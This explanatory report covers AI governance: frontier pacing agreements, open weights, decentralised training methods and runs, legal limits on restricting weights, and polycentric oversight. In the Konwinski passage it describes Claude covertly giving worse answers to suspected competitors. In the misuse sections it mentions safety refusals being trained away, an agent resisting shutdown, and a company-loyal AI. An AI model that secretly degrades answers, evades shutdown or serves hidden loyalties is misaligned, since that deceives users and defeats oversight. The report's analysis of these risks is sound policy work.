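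The plan has three parts. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and has since begun working with evaluators.

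Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could show that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. In September, Musk publicly supported Amodei's proposal. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and OpenAI put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. These responses show that a company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, although it is much easier to make a public statement than to delay a model.

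Evaluators could report publicly that a company had broken its promise, but could not punish it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without penalties, a company that expected to win the race might accept the embarrassment of being caught. Evaluators would be even less useful if all the companies decided to drop the limits together.

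Agreements between rivals also raise a legal problem. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing not to compete, may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that less than a week later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal by publicly agreeing to slow down, and that customers will get less for their money.

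In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that meet to agree on how fast to improve their models could also agree to fix prices or keep out smaller rivals. In the extreme, they would become a single project that no government controlled. Outsiders could reduce this danger by taking part in the talks or publishing the terms. In Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, state lawmakers want the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify, but not as a replacement for legislation.

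In November, Amodei also called for binding law. One proposal would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Another would let the government block a release, or a company's internal use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic offered to try a 14-day waiting period and to delay one training run by six weeks.

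The AI Futures Project has modelled how much time such measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
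| 14-day wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| One six-week delay to a training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |

The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods do more because they stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Even so, the longest delay in the table is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

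A law would make it harder for one company to drop the limits, but the government could still lift them for every company at once, and would be most tempted to if China seemed close to catching up. The Trump administration already objects that the United States can't pause because China won't. Amodei answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, just as Cold War treaties capped missiles without removing either side's deterrent.

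AI development is harder to inspect than missile stockpiles because a country can train a model in an ordinary-looking data centre. Amodei therefore ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Lifland would start with an American pause in AI research, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If China still raced ahead, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay in front.

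## Can AI be trained and run without a central owner?

Merging AI companies, or slowing them all down together, would still leave a few organisations deciding what AI everyone else can use. Some researchers and companies want AI that no single organisation controls. Anyone with enough chips can already run a capable model themselves, because companies have published some. Training one without a central owner is much harder, and the largest attempts have used about a thousandth of the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

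### What open weights change for users

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), the hospital can download the file and run the model on its own computers. The developer can no longer withdraw that model, raise its price or replace it with a new version. An order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would leave the hospital's copy working. The hospital can keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes, or train it further on its own records.

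A model without a central owner still needs chips and electricity. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 535 billion parameters takes up 1,070 gigabytes, so it needs at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Cruz's *Orion-100B* gives a rental price of $1.25 an hour for an older Nvidia chip with that much memory, or about $153,000 a year for 14. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the cost, usually with a small loss of quality. A hospital group could afford this, but a village clinic probably couldn't. If the hospital rents its chips, the cloud company can still fail or close the hospital's account, but the hospital can move the model file to another provider.

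The model file still reflects the developer's choices, including any gaps in the training data. The developer also decides whether to publish the next model. Users can keep the old one indefinitely, but it will gradually fall behind newer models.

Governments can't delete the hospital's copy, but they can make it risky to use. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, of distillation, which means training a model on answers from someone else's model. The Treasury threatened sanctions the same week, according to ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and security professionals. If sanctions covered a model's developer, an American hospital's lawyers might tell it to stop using the model, even though its copy still worked.

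Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal how the developer made them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that dividing AI into "open" and "closed" oversimplifies, because a developer can publish some components and keep others private. They add that technology giants can use openness to entrench their own power. For example, a company that sells cloud computing may gain from giving away a model because customers will rent its machines to run it.

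The Marin project is much more open. It publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes, so anyone can watch the training. In September 2026 it began training a 535-billion-parameter model, in what Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the largest open and live training run in history. But the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing power, and the run could hardly have started without one wealthy donor.

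### How far behind are open models?

Leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, depending on the measure, according to a report by Britain's AI Security Institute described in the legal publication Lawfare. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 that month. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026.

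The best open-weight models are Chinese, and many American start-ups and businesses use them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Meta and a start-up called Reflection AI among the American publishers. A hospital that wants to avoid American providers will therefore probably get a model whose defaults a Chinese company chose. That company can't cut off the hospital's access, which is a gain, but the hospital has to test the model at least as carefully as it would an American one.

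A six-month delay hardly matters for sorting referrals, but it matters more to someone defending a network against attackers who have the newest models.

### Why training needs fast connections

Almost all capable open-weight models come from companies with large data centres. Publishing a model's weights spreads control over how it is used, but those companies still decide whether to release another. To stop depending on them, people would have to pool their own machines and train models together over the internet.

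The main obstacle to decentralised training is the amount of data the machines have to exchange. In ordinary training, many chips each process a different batch of data and calculate a small improvement to the model. They then combine these improvements so that every chip continues from the same parameters. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this happens several times a second. Special cables make such frequent exchanges possible inside a data centre.

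Now suppose the chips are in different cities. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If the machines do this at each of 100,000 training steps, they will spend 185 days just sending data. At a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each step would need about 44 minutes of sending. For a model with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training over such connections would take 5,000 years.

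### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets each site work alone for a long time before it talks to the others. A site may be one computer or a whole data centre, but it must hold a complete copy of the model. Each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Each site *r* trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting anyone, and ends with slightly different parameters, *θ*ᵣ.
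3. Each site works out how far its copy has moved, Δᵣ = *θ* − *θ*ᵣ.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them to get Δ.
5. Every site goes back to the old *θ* and applies the average, so the new parameters are *θ* − *α*Δ, where *α* sets the size of the step. The next round starts from there.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 10, and two sites move it to 8 and 9. They have lowered it by 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. If *α* is 1, both sites start the next round at 8.5, halfway between their two values. The original version of DiLoCo also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so the model keeps moving in a direction that has worked.

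Each exchange is as large as before, but if the sites exchange only every 500 steps, 100,000 steps require 200 exchanges. At 160 seconds each, the exchanges take less than nine hours in total instead of 185 days. Douillard and colleagues found that the resulting model was only slightly worse.

A model trained across many sites is worse than one trained in a single data centre with the same computing power, because the sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately and averaging them doesn't fully correct this. The gap grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

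Sites can also make each exchange smaller. *Covenant-72B*, the largest such project so far, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each took 2 bits for its rough value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report that the sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange their changes, so they were training about 94.5% of the time.

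DiLoCo is little help to someone with a single gaming computer, which can't hold a large model. Another method splits the model's layers between machines, each of which passes its results to the next. This normally requires even more traffic, but *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) compresses the intermediate results about a hundredfold. Splitting the layers also suits large models, because the calculation grows faster than the traffic as a model gets wider.

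### One owner's machines or many people's?

Large companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) therefore distinguishes between distributed and decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates machines that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and no central body coordinates them.

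Only decentralised training spreads control. Distributed training may even concentrate it by helping the richest companies get around electricity shortages. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a training run that would use 10 gigawatts, more than any single town could easily supply, spread over about a dozen sites with one owner. Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to stay ahead because they already have far more chips and can quickly copy any method that works.

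### The largest runs so far

The table's estimates of computing power use the standard rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) that a model reads in training. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who supplied the machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
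| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors, up to 14 sites at once | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 contributors, about 17 at once | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | Close to a centralised test run |
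| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 chips in five American data centres | Stopped after two days |
| Grok 4, for comparison | Unpublished | Unpublished | About 5 × 10²⁶ | One company | A frontier model in 2025 |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that strangers can train a useful model together. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B (65.6%), which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Its chat version scored 63.9% on school mathematics problems, against 79.0% for K2-Chat, another older model of similar size.

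Pluralis-8B is smaller but allowed more kinds of people to take part. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, and training continued throughout. For the same amount of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have. The 330 machines may have had fewer than 330 independent owners.

Claims about the "largest" run often depend on what is being counted. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 1/700 of the computing power, and Cruz describes Orion-100B as a demonstration of the system. The company 0G makes a rival claim for a 107-billion-parameter system called DiLoCoX, but 0G's own published comparison lists DiLoCoX as a general training framework and Covenant-72B as a training run.

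By December 2025, the computing power used in decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that month that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years at those rates, though it doubted they could keep up the pace that long. Growth has probably slowed since. Covenant-72B, which was already in training at the time, used less than twice as much computing power as Consilience.

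Chips are plentiful in principle, because even the largest data centre holds less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. The difficulty is getting their owners to contribute. The largest volunteer computing project was Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. Epoch AI estimates that a network of that size could carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. The computers that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a frontier model. The owners of those computers earn money for every block they process, but nobody has yet shown how contributors to a shared model would earn back a comparable sum.

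Some kinds of training need less communication. A model can learn to reason by attempting many problems and adjusting towards the attempts that succeed. Contributors can make the attempts on separate machines and send in only the results. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way, but it started from QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and published. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to have ended up worse than QwQ-32B, though decentralisation may not have been the cause.

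Decentralised training might let hospitals learn from one another's patient records, which no large company can easily offer because the records are too sensitive to pool in one place. Several hospitals could each train a shared model on their own records and exchange only the changes to the model. A rare symptom that appears twice a year in each hospital might then appear often enough across fifty of them for the model to learn it. The exchanged changes can still reveal something about individual patients, so the hospitals would need further protection.

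### What decentralised networks still depend on

Anyone could join Covenant-72B without permission, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz puts the cost at about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month, and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz's company has an interest in this criticism because it is building a rival system that needs only one chip per contributor, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

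The network also relied on a program called a validator, which tested whether each contribution improved the model and rejected work that looked copied or careless. Without these checks, a stranger could submit rubbish or try to plant a hidden behaviour. But whoever controls the validator can also exclude honest contributors. The sites exchanged their changes through Cloudflare's storage service, so a failure like Cloudflare's in November 2025 could have halted all of them at once.

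Payments came through Bittensor, a network that rewards contributors with its own digital token, TAO. In April 2026, a month after publishing its results, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network and called its governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The news site Unchained reports that Dare also accused Steeves of stopping the token payments that were Covenant's income and arranging large sales of TAO to pressure the company. TAO's price fell 15%. Dare's allegations are one side of a dispute about money. If they are true, one person could cut off the income of the project that had done most to show that decentralised training works.

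Pluralis-8B has a different weak point. A single program, the Authorizer, admits every machine and assigns it one of the model's seven parts, and the developer, Pluralis Research, hosts the services that save the model's progress. No contributor holds more than one part, so none can take the whole model, but the company might be able to exclude contributors or assemble a complete copy for itself. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* acknowledges this kind of dependence, and describes Nous's Psyche network, which trained Consilience, as starting with approved members and becoming fully decentralised later.

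Pluralis hopes eventually to make it impossible to extract the weights from the network, so that contributors can charge for use of the model they built. This would provide a way to pay them, but it would remove the main benefit of open weights. The hospital could not keep its own copy and would again be renting access, this time from a network whose rules it would have to trust. Many of these networks let token holders vote on the rules, which gives the most power to whoever owns the most tokens.

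Almost all of this work also relies on Nvidia. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B used its chips, and so does nearly every company that publishes open weights. Decentralised training changes who can use chips for training, but it doesn't increase the number of companies that make them.

### Misuse, recall and shutdown

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so one developer's mistaken decision is enough to release dangerous abilities everywhere. This makes open weights a clear example of the unilateralist's curse.

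Users can also remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs, like the classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5, and anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the model, and a user can usually train them away at low cost. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, it would in effect have published Mythos 5's hacking abilities too, since only safeguards separate the two models.

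Misuse of open models is hard to count because a copy on someone's own computer sends the developer no record of their requests. The evidence about what the models can do is better. In July 2026 Lawfare predicted that open-weight models would soon be capable of the kind of hacking that OpenAI's agents had carried out against Hugging Face. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, and a stronger unreleased one. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol should appear between about November 2026 and February 2027.

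The harm from publishing a model should be judged against what people could do without it. A criminal who can already use a stronger closed model through a stolen account gains less from a weaker open one. Kryś and colleagues recommend the same comparison for decentralised AI, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

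Misuse of an open model may be limited without recalling the model. Large models need expensive chips, which most people rent. A cloud company that notices a customer using an open model to attack hospitals can close the account, just as Anthropic could with one of its own customers. Stout argues that companies which provide access are often the best placed to stop abuse. This should work fairly well against ordinary criminals, but not against a government or gang with its own data centre.

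A fully decentralised network would remove even this check. If thousands of home computers each ran a small part of a model, nobody could switch it off by closing one account or one building. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem and say that developers of decentralised AI recognise it but have no clear solution. The problem would be most serious if the model were an agent that nobody had told to stop in time, or that resisted attempts to stop it. No training network is fully decentralised yet, and the weak points that make Bittensor and Pluralis less independent than they seem also mean that the authorities have someone to contact.

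A developer could also use the same methods to avoid regulation, by splitting one large training run between several cloud providers so that each part looked too small for the rules to apply. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, which would give a provider few signs of a split run. Providers could detect the split by comparing records, but they would first have to agree to share them.

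### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders get the models too. In July 2026, 77 companies and organisations signed a letter asking the American government to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Some signatories would profit from wider use of open models, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

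If attackers and defenders get a model on the same day, attackers benefit more, because they can often act before defenders have finished repairing their systems. For example, if attackers can turn a new flaw into a working attack in three days and a typical hospital takes 30 days to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 27 days. Attackers also need only one hospital that is late, so defenders have to repair all of them in time.

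Defenders do much better if they get a head start. If the companies that write hospital software can use a closed model for four months before an equally capable open one appears, they can repair many of the flaws that attackers could find with the open model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 was meant to give defenders this kind of head start. The lag between closed and open models is useful for security, but it would be less useful if it shrank to a few weeks or if software companies failed to use the time.

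Defenders can lose their head start if it depends on one company's list of approved defenders. In June, foreign organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost it for weeks through no fault of their own. An open model would have been weaker, but they would still have had it. Stout favours keeping both open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. For software, this seems right as long as the strongest hacking abilities reach defenders first.

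The argument that open models also help defenders is much weaker for biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to every customer in a day, but even a vaccine that researchers design in a week takes months to test, manufacture and give to everyone. If an open model could substantially help someone make such a weapon, giving the same model to doctors would not offset the danger. This is the strongest reason to test models for that ability before publishing them.

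### Can governments restrict weights?

Most of the legal debate concerns the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech. Courts there are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding a publication in advance. If publishing model weights counts as speech, a law that requires permission first will be hard to defend.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the First Amendment usually doesn't protect distributing model weights. On this view, programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but weights are billions of numbers that mainly tell a machine what to do. Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that a restriction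 served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary.

Both sides draw on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about which posts to show are protected, much as a newspaper editor's are. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, compares an AI company's decisions about training data and safeguards to these choices, and adds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. But Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* points out that almost every justice in that case doubted whether decisions made with AI tools were protected speech, at least in that setting.

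Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. A chatbot may express an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds, so its answer is hard to treat as one person's message to another. Some AI laws could still be unconstitutional. On this view, a law that requires testing whether a model can help make a pathogen should be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that punishes a developer for the political opinions its model expresses.

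The government may have some room to act even if weights turn out to be speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave it a narrow path. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system before courts settle the question. The Supreme Court provided a model for such protections in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's film censorship and said that a censor must decide quickly, prove the case for a ban and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The secret and open-ended restrictions of June 2026 would have failed all of these tests.

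A restriction also has to be practical. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. An American law could stop Meta, but not Moonshot, from publishing a model. It could forbid American companies to use or host Kimi K3, but that would take the model away from law-abiding hospitals without stopping foreign attackers from using it. Controls on chips might slow the development of Moonshot's next model, but they would not slow the spread of Kimi K3.

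The US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall. MacCarthy thinks excluding them is a mistake. Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open weights, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if open ones became less useful, whether or not its safety concerns are sincere.

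Decentralised training would make such rules harder to apply, because a review before publication requires an identifiable developer. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computing power at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk, so few regulators have had to consider the problem. A network the size of Folding@home could pass that threshold in less than two months. Regulators would then have to decide whether the responsible developer was the company that wrote the software, the operator of the validator, or each of the several thousand people who lent a computer.

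## Can authority over AI be divided among many bodies?

A network that trains a model on thousands of people's computers still needs someone to set its rules, just as a company or public laboratory does. Polycentric governance divides this job among several independent authorities that overlap and check one another. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying when such arrangements work.

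### When shared authority works

Ostrom and her colleagues compared farmer-run and government-run irrigation systems in Nepal, eventually gathering records on 229 of them. Farmers who ran their own systems generally grew more rice, shared water more fairly and kept the channels in better repair. They met regularly, wrote their own rules, appointed people to watch the water and punished rule-breakers.

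Research on American cities found something similar. In the 1950s, many scholars thought it chaotic for one metropolitan area to have dozens of small governments. Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, recalls that her team never found a large police department that served neighbourhoods better than smaller departments in the same area. However, policing was more efficient where only a few bodies provided support services such as radio communications and crime laboratories, so the best arrangement divided some functions and centralised others.

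Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tend to have. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses these features to classify ways of sharing data, computing power and models. AI currently has few of the eight features in full.

| Feature | How far AI has it |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what people share and who may use it | A public computing centre can set limits. The developer of a published model can't. |
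| Rules that suit local conditions, and users who contribute | Partly. Hospitals can add instructions to a model but can't see or change most of its defaults. |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Rarely. Company staff write the rules for most leading models. |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly. Outside evaluators test models but often need the company's permission. |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Unevenly. EU law provides for fines, but the American order of June 2026 took two models offline within hours. |
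| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Mostly missing. A customer who loses a model has to go to court. |
| Governments that let users organise themselves | Partly. Patients can form a data cooperative, but antitrust law may deter companies from agreeing on limits. |
| Small bodies that fit within larger ones | Partly. States, countries and the EU have rules, but no international body can stop a dangerous model. |

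Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over 100 studies that tested these principles, and about two-thirds of the studies supported them. But the principles come from research on shared natural resources. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues also note in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* that people often simply assume polycentric governance is effective.

AI is a harder case than irrigation. Farmers who take too much water damage a system they depend on, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model may profit while strangers are harmed. A farmer can also see a neighbour's open sluice gate, but nobody outside a company can easily see what it is training. And farmers can learn from a bad season, while a mistake with a model that helps someone make a biological weapon might be irreversible.

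The frontier companies resemble Ostrom's groups in that there are few of them and their leaders know one another. She and her colleagues ran laboratory experiments in which eight people drew on a shared resource, and everyone earned more if everyone held back. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines reached about 90% of the best possible return, after subtracting the fines. This suggests that companies could keep an agreement to slow down if they could detect and punish cheating. But the players were protecting their own earnings, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether companies would protect anyone else.

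### Separating powers among states, companies, people and AI

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose separating powers over AI much as the American constitution separates them within government. They count four actors: people, the state, companies and AI systems. They include AI systems because these already make decisions that institutions used to make, such as who gets a loan. They do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights.

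An actor can hold five kinds of power: over money, knowledge, the stories people hear, decisions that others accept as binding, and physical force and infrastructure. When one actor gains too much of one kind, policymakers should strengthen the others. The proposed measures move power in different directions.

| Measure | Who loses power | Who gains it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments with a local veto | Companies and national officials | Communities where someone wants to use the AI |
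| Expiry dates on an AI system's authority to decide | AI systems and the agencies that use them | Whoever votes on renewal |
| Oversight bodies that can demand documents | Companies | Independent officials |
| Bans on AI deciding criminal sentences or asylum claims | AI systems and their sellers | Judges and officials |
| Public AI infrastructure | Companies | The state and the public |

Local vetoes can divide authority over uses of AI whose effects are mostly local, but they can't protect a town from AI used elsewhere. A town could refuse to let its hospital sort referrals with AI, and most of the consequences would fall on the town. But its veto would not stop hackers in another country from using a model to attack the hospital.

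Treating AI as a fourth actor is the weakest part of the scheme. Separated powers work because each branch has its own reasons to resist the others, but an AI system gets its aims from the company that trains it. If that company made the system secretly loyal to it, the company would control the fourth actor. Most of the ways Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI can check the other actors are also harms, such as manipulating people's choices or acting faster than regulators can. In practice, their plan relies on people, states and companies to check one another. It also assumes a liberal democracy, as they acknowledge, so it offers little protection in a country whose leader already controls the courts.

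### Several regulators and auditors

A more modest plan leaves companies in charge of their models but has several bodies watch them. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes making developers responsible for testing and documentation, and organisations that use AI responsible for monitoring it locally. Regulators would set and enforce standards, and the public would criticise and apply pressure. Under this plan, a hospital that noticed its model underrating a symptom would have a duty to act, even if the developer's tests looked good.

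In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose a detailed version for finance. Software beside each model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds, and the bank's own systems would combine reports from all its models. Regulators would run AI agents to look across many banks for patterns no single bank could see, such as trading systems that have learned to collude. Independent auditors would form the last layer. These parts would differ in design so that an attacker who takes over some can't take over the rest.

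Divided oversight has left gaps in practice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines the software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. States choose their own tools, so no single failure can affect the whole country. But no body monitors the tools nationally, there is no standard system for reporting errors, and states don't share data on the tools' performance. As a result, a fault that one state discovers could continue in another for years.

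Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more highly for accountability. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025. It publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. These are one person's ratings, and the FDA's devices are mostly narrow systems that its staff can still assess. Even so, the comparison suggests that one well-equipped regulator can be easier to hold to account than fifty that don't talk to each other.

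Adding a second regulator can reduce safety if each relies on the other. Suppose one regulator working alone catches 80% of serious faults. Two working independently, each catching 80%, would together miss only 4%. But if each puts in less effort because of the other, and their individual catch rates fall to 50%, they would together miss 25%, which is worse than the 20% that one would miss alone. Giving each regulator a defined task, and publishing which of them missed a fault, would make this less likely.

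Companies may also look for the most lenient authority, a practice called forum shopping. Ostrom describes similar problems in climate policy, where a strict rule in one place can push polluting factories to another. An AI developer could move its training to a country with weaker rules. The EU's AI Act limits the benefit of moving by covering any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. That doesn't help if the developer only uses the model internally.

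Auditors can be lenient too. Ostrom cites a study of 93 randomly chosen projects that earned credits for reducing emissions. In most cases, the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each. AI companies that hire their own auditors, as leading American developers have promised to do, could choose ones that ask few questions. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee charged to every developer.

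### Acting fast without one person in charge

Dividing authority can slow decisions, which is dangerous when attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours. One solution is to make it easy to stop a model briefly but hard to stop it for long.

Suppose five regulators each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, and they err independently. Any one of them can stop the model for three days, but a longer stop needs three of the five to agree. On average, they will stop 41% of safe models, but fewer than 1% for longer than three days. If those longer stops last 18 days, like the one in June 2026, customers lose an average of about 1.4 days of access per safe model judged. With a single regulator that errs equally often and whose stops always last 18 days, they lose 1.8 days.

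The five regulators are also much less likely to miss a real danger. If each has a 10% chance of missing it, the chance that all five miss it is 0.001%. These benefits shrink if the regulators rely on the same tests.

The five regulators interrupt service about four times as often, a drawback that the averages don't show. If a hospital can sort referrals by hand for only two days, many three-day stops could harm it more than a rare long one. The rules would therefore need to require that an older version of the model stay available during a short stop, unless that version had the same fault.

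### Public computers and a research commons

Publicly owned AI would give governments, universities or users some of the control that companies have over computing power. Garrido-Merchán points to two programmes that give researchers access to publicly funded computers, the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC. As of 2026, EuroHPC's machines include JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with a budget of about €500 million. It opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100.

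By that measure, OpenAI alone was using about 70 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. If one project had all of JUPITER and ran it at 40% of its top speed, it would need about 20 months to do as much computation as it took to train Grok 4. In reality, the project would have to share the machine with climate scientists and many others.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes something much larger in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. One of his reasons is a policy that Anthropic adopted in 2026 and dropped after criticism. Under it, Claude could give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing model, without telling them. He objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

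He accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. A commons might do more good by checking frontier models than by competing with them. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and researchers who don't need a company's money or computers can publish unwelcome results. They would still need access to the model, which public money alone can't buy if the company refuses.

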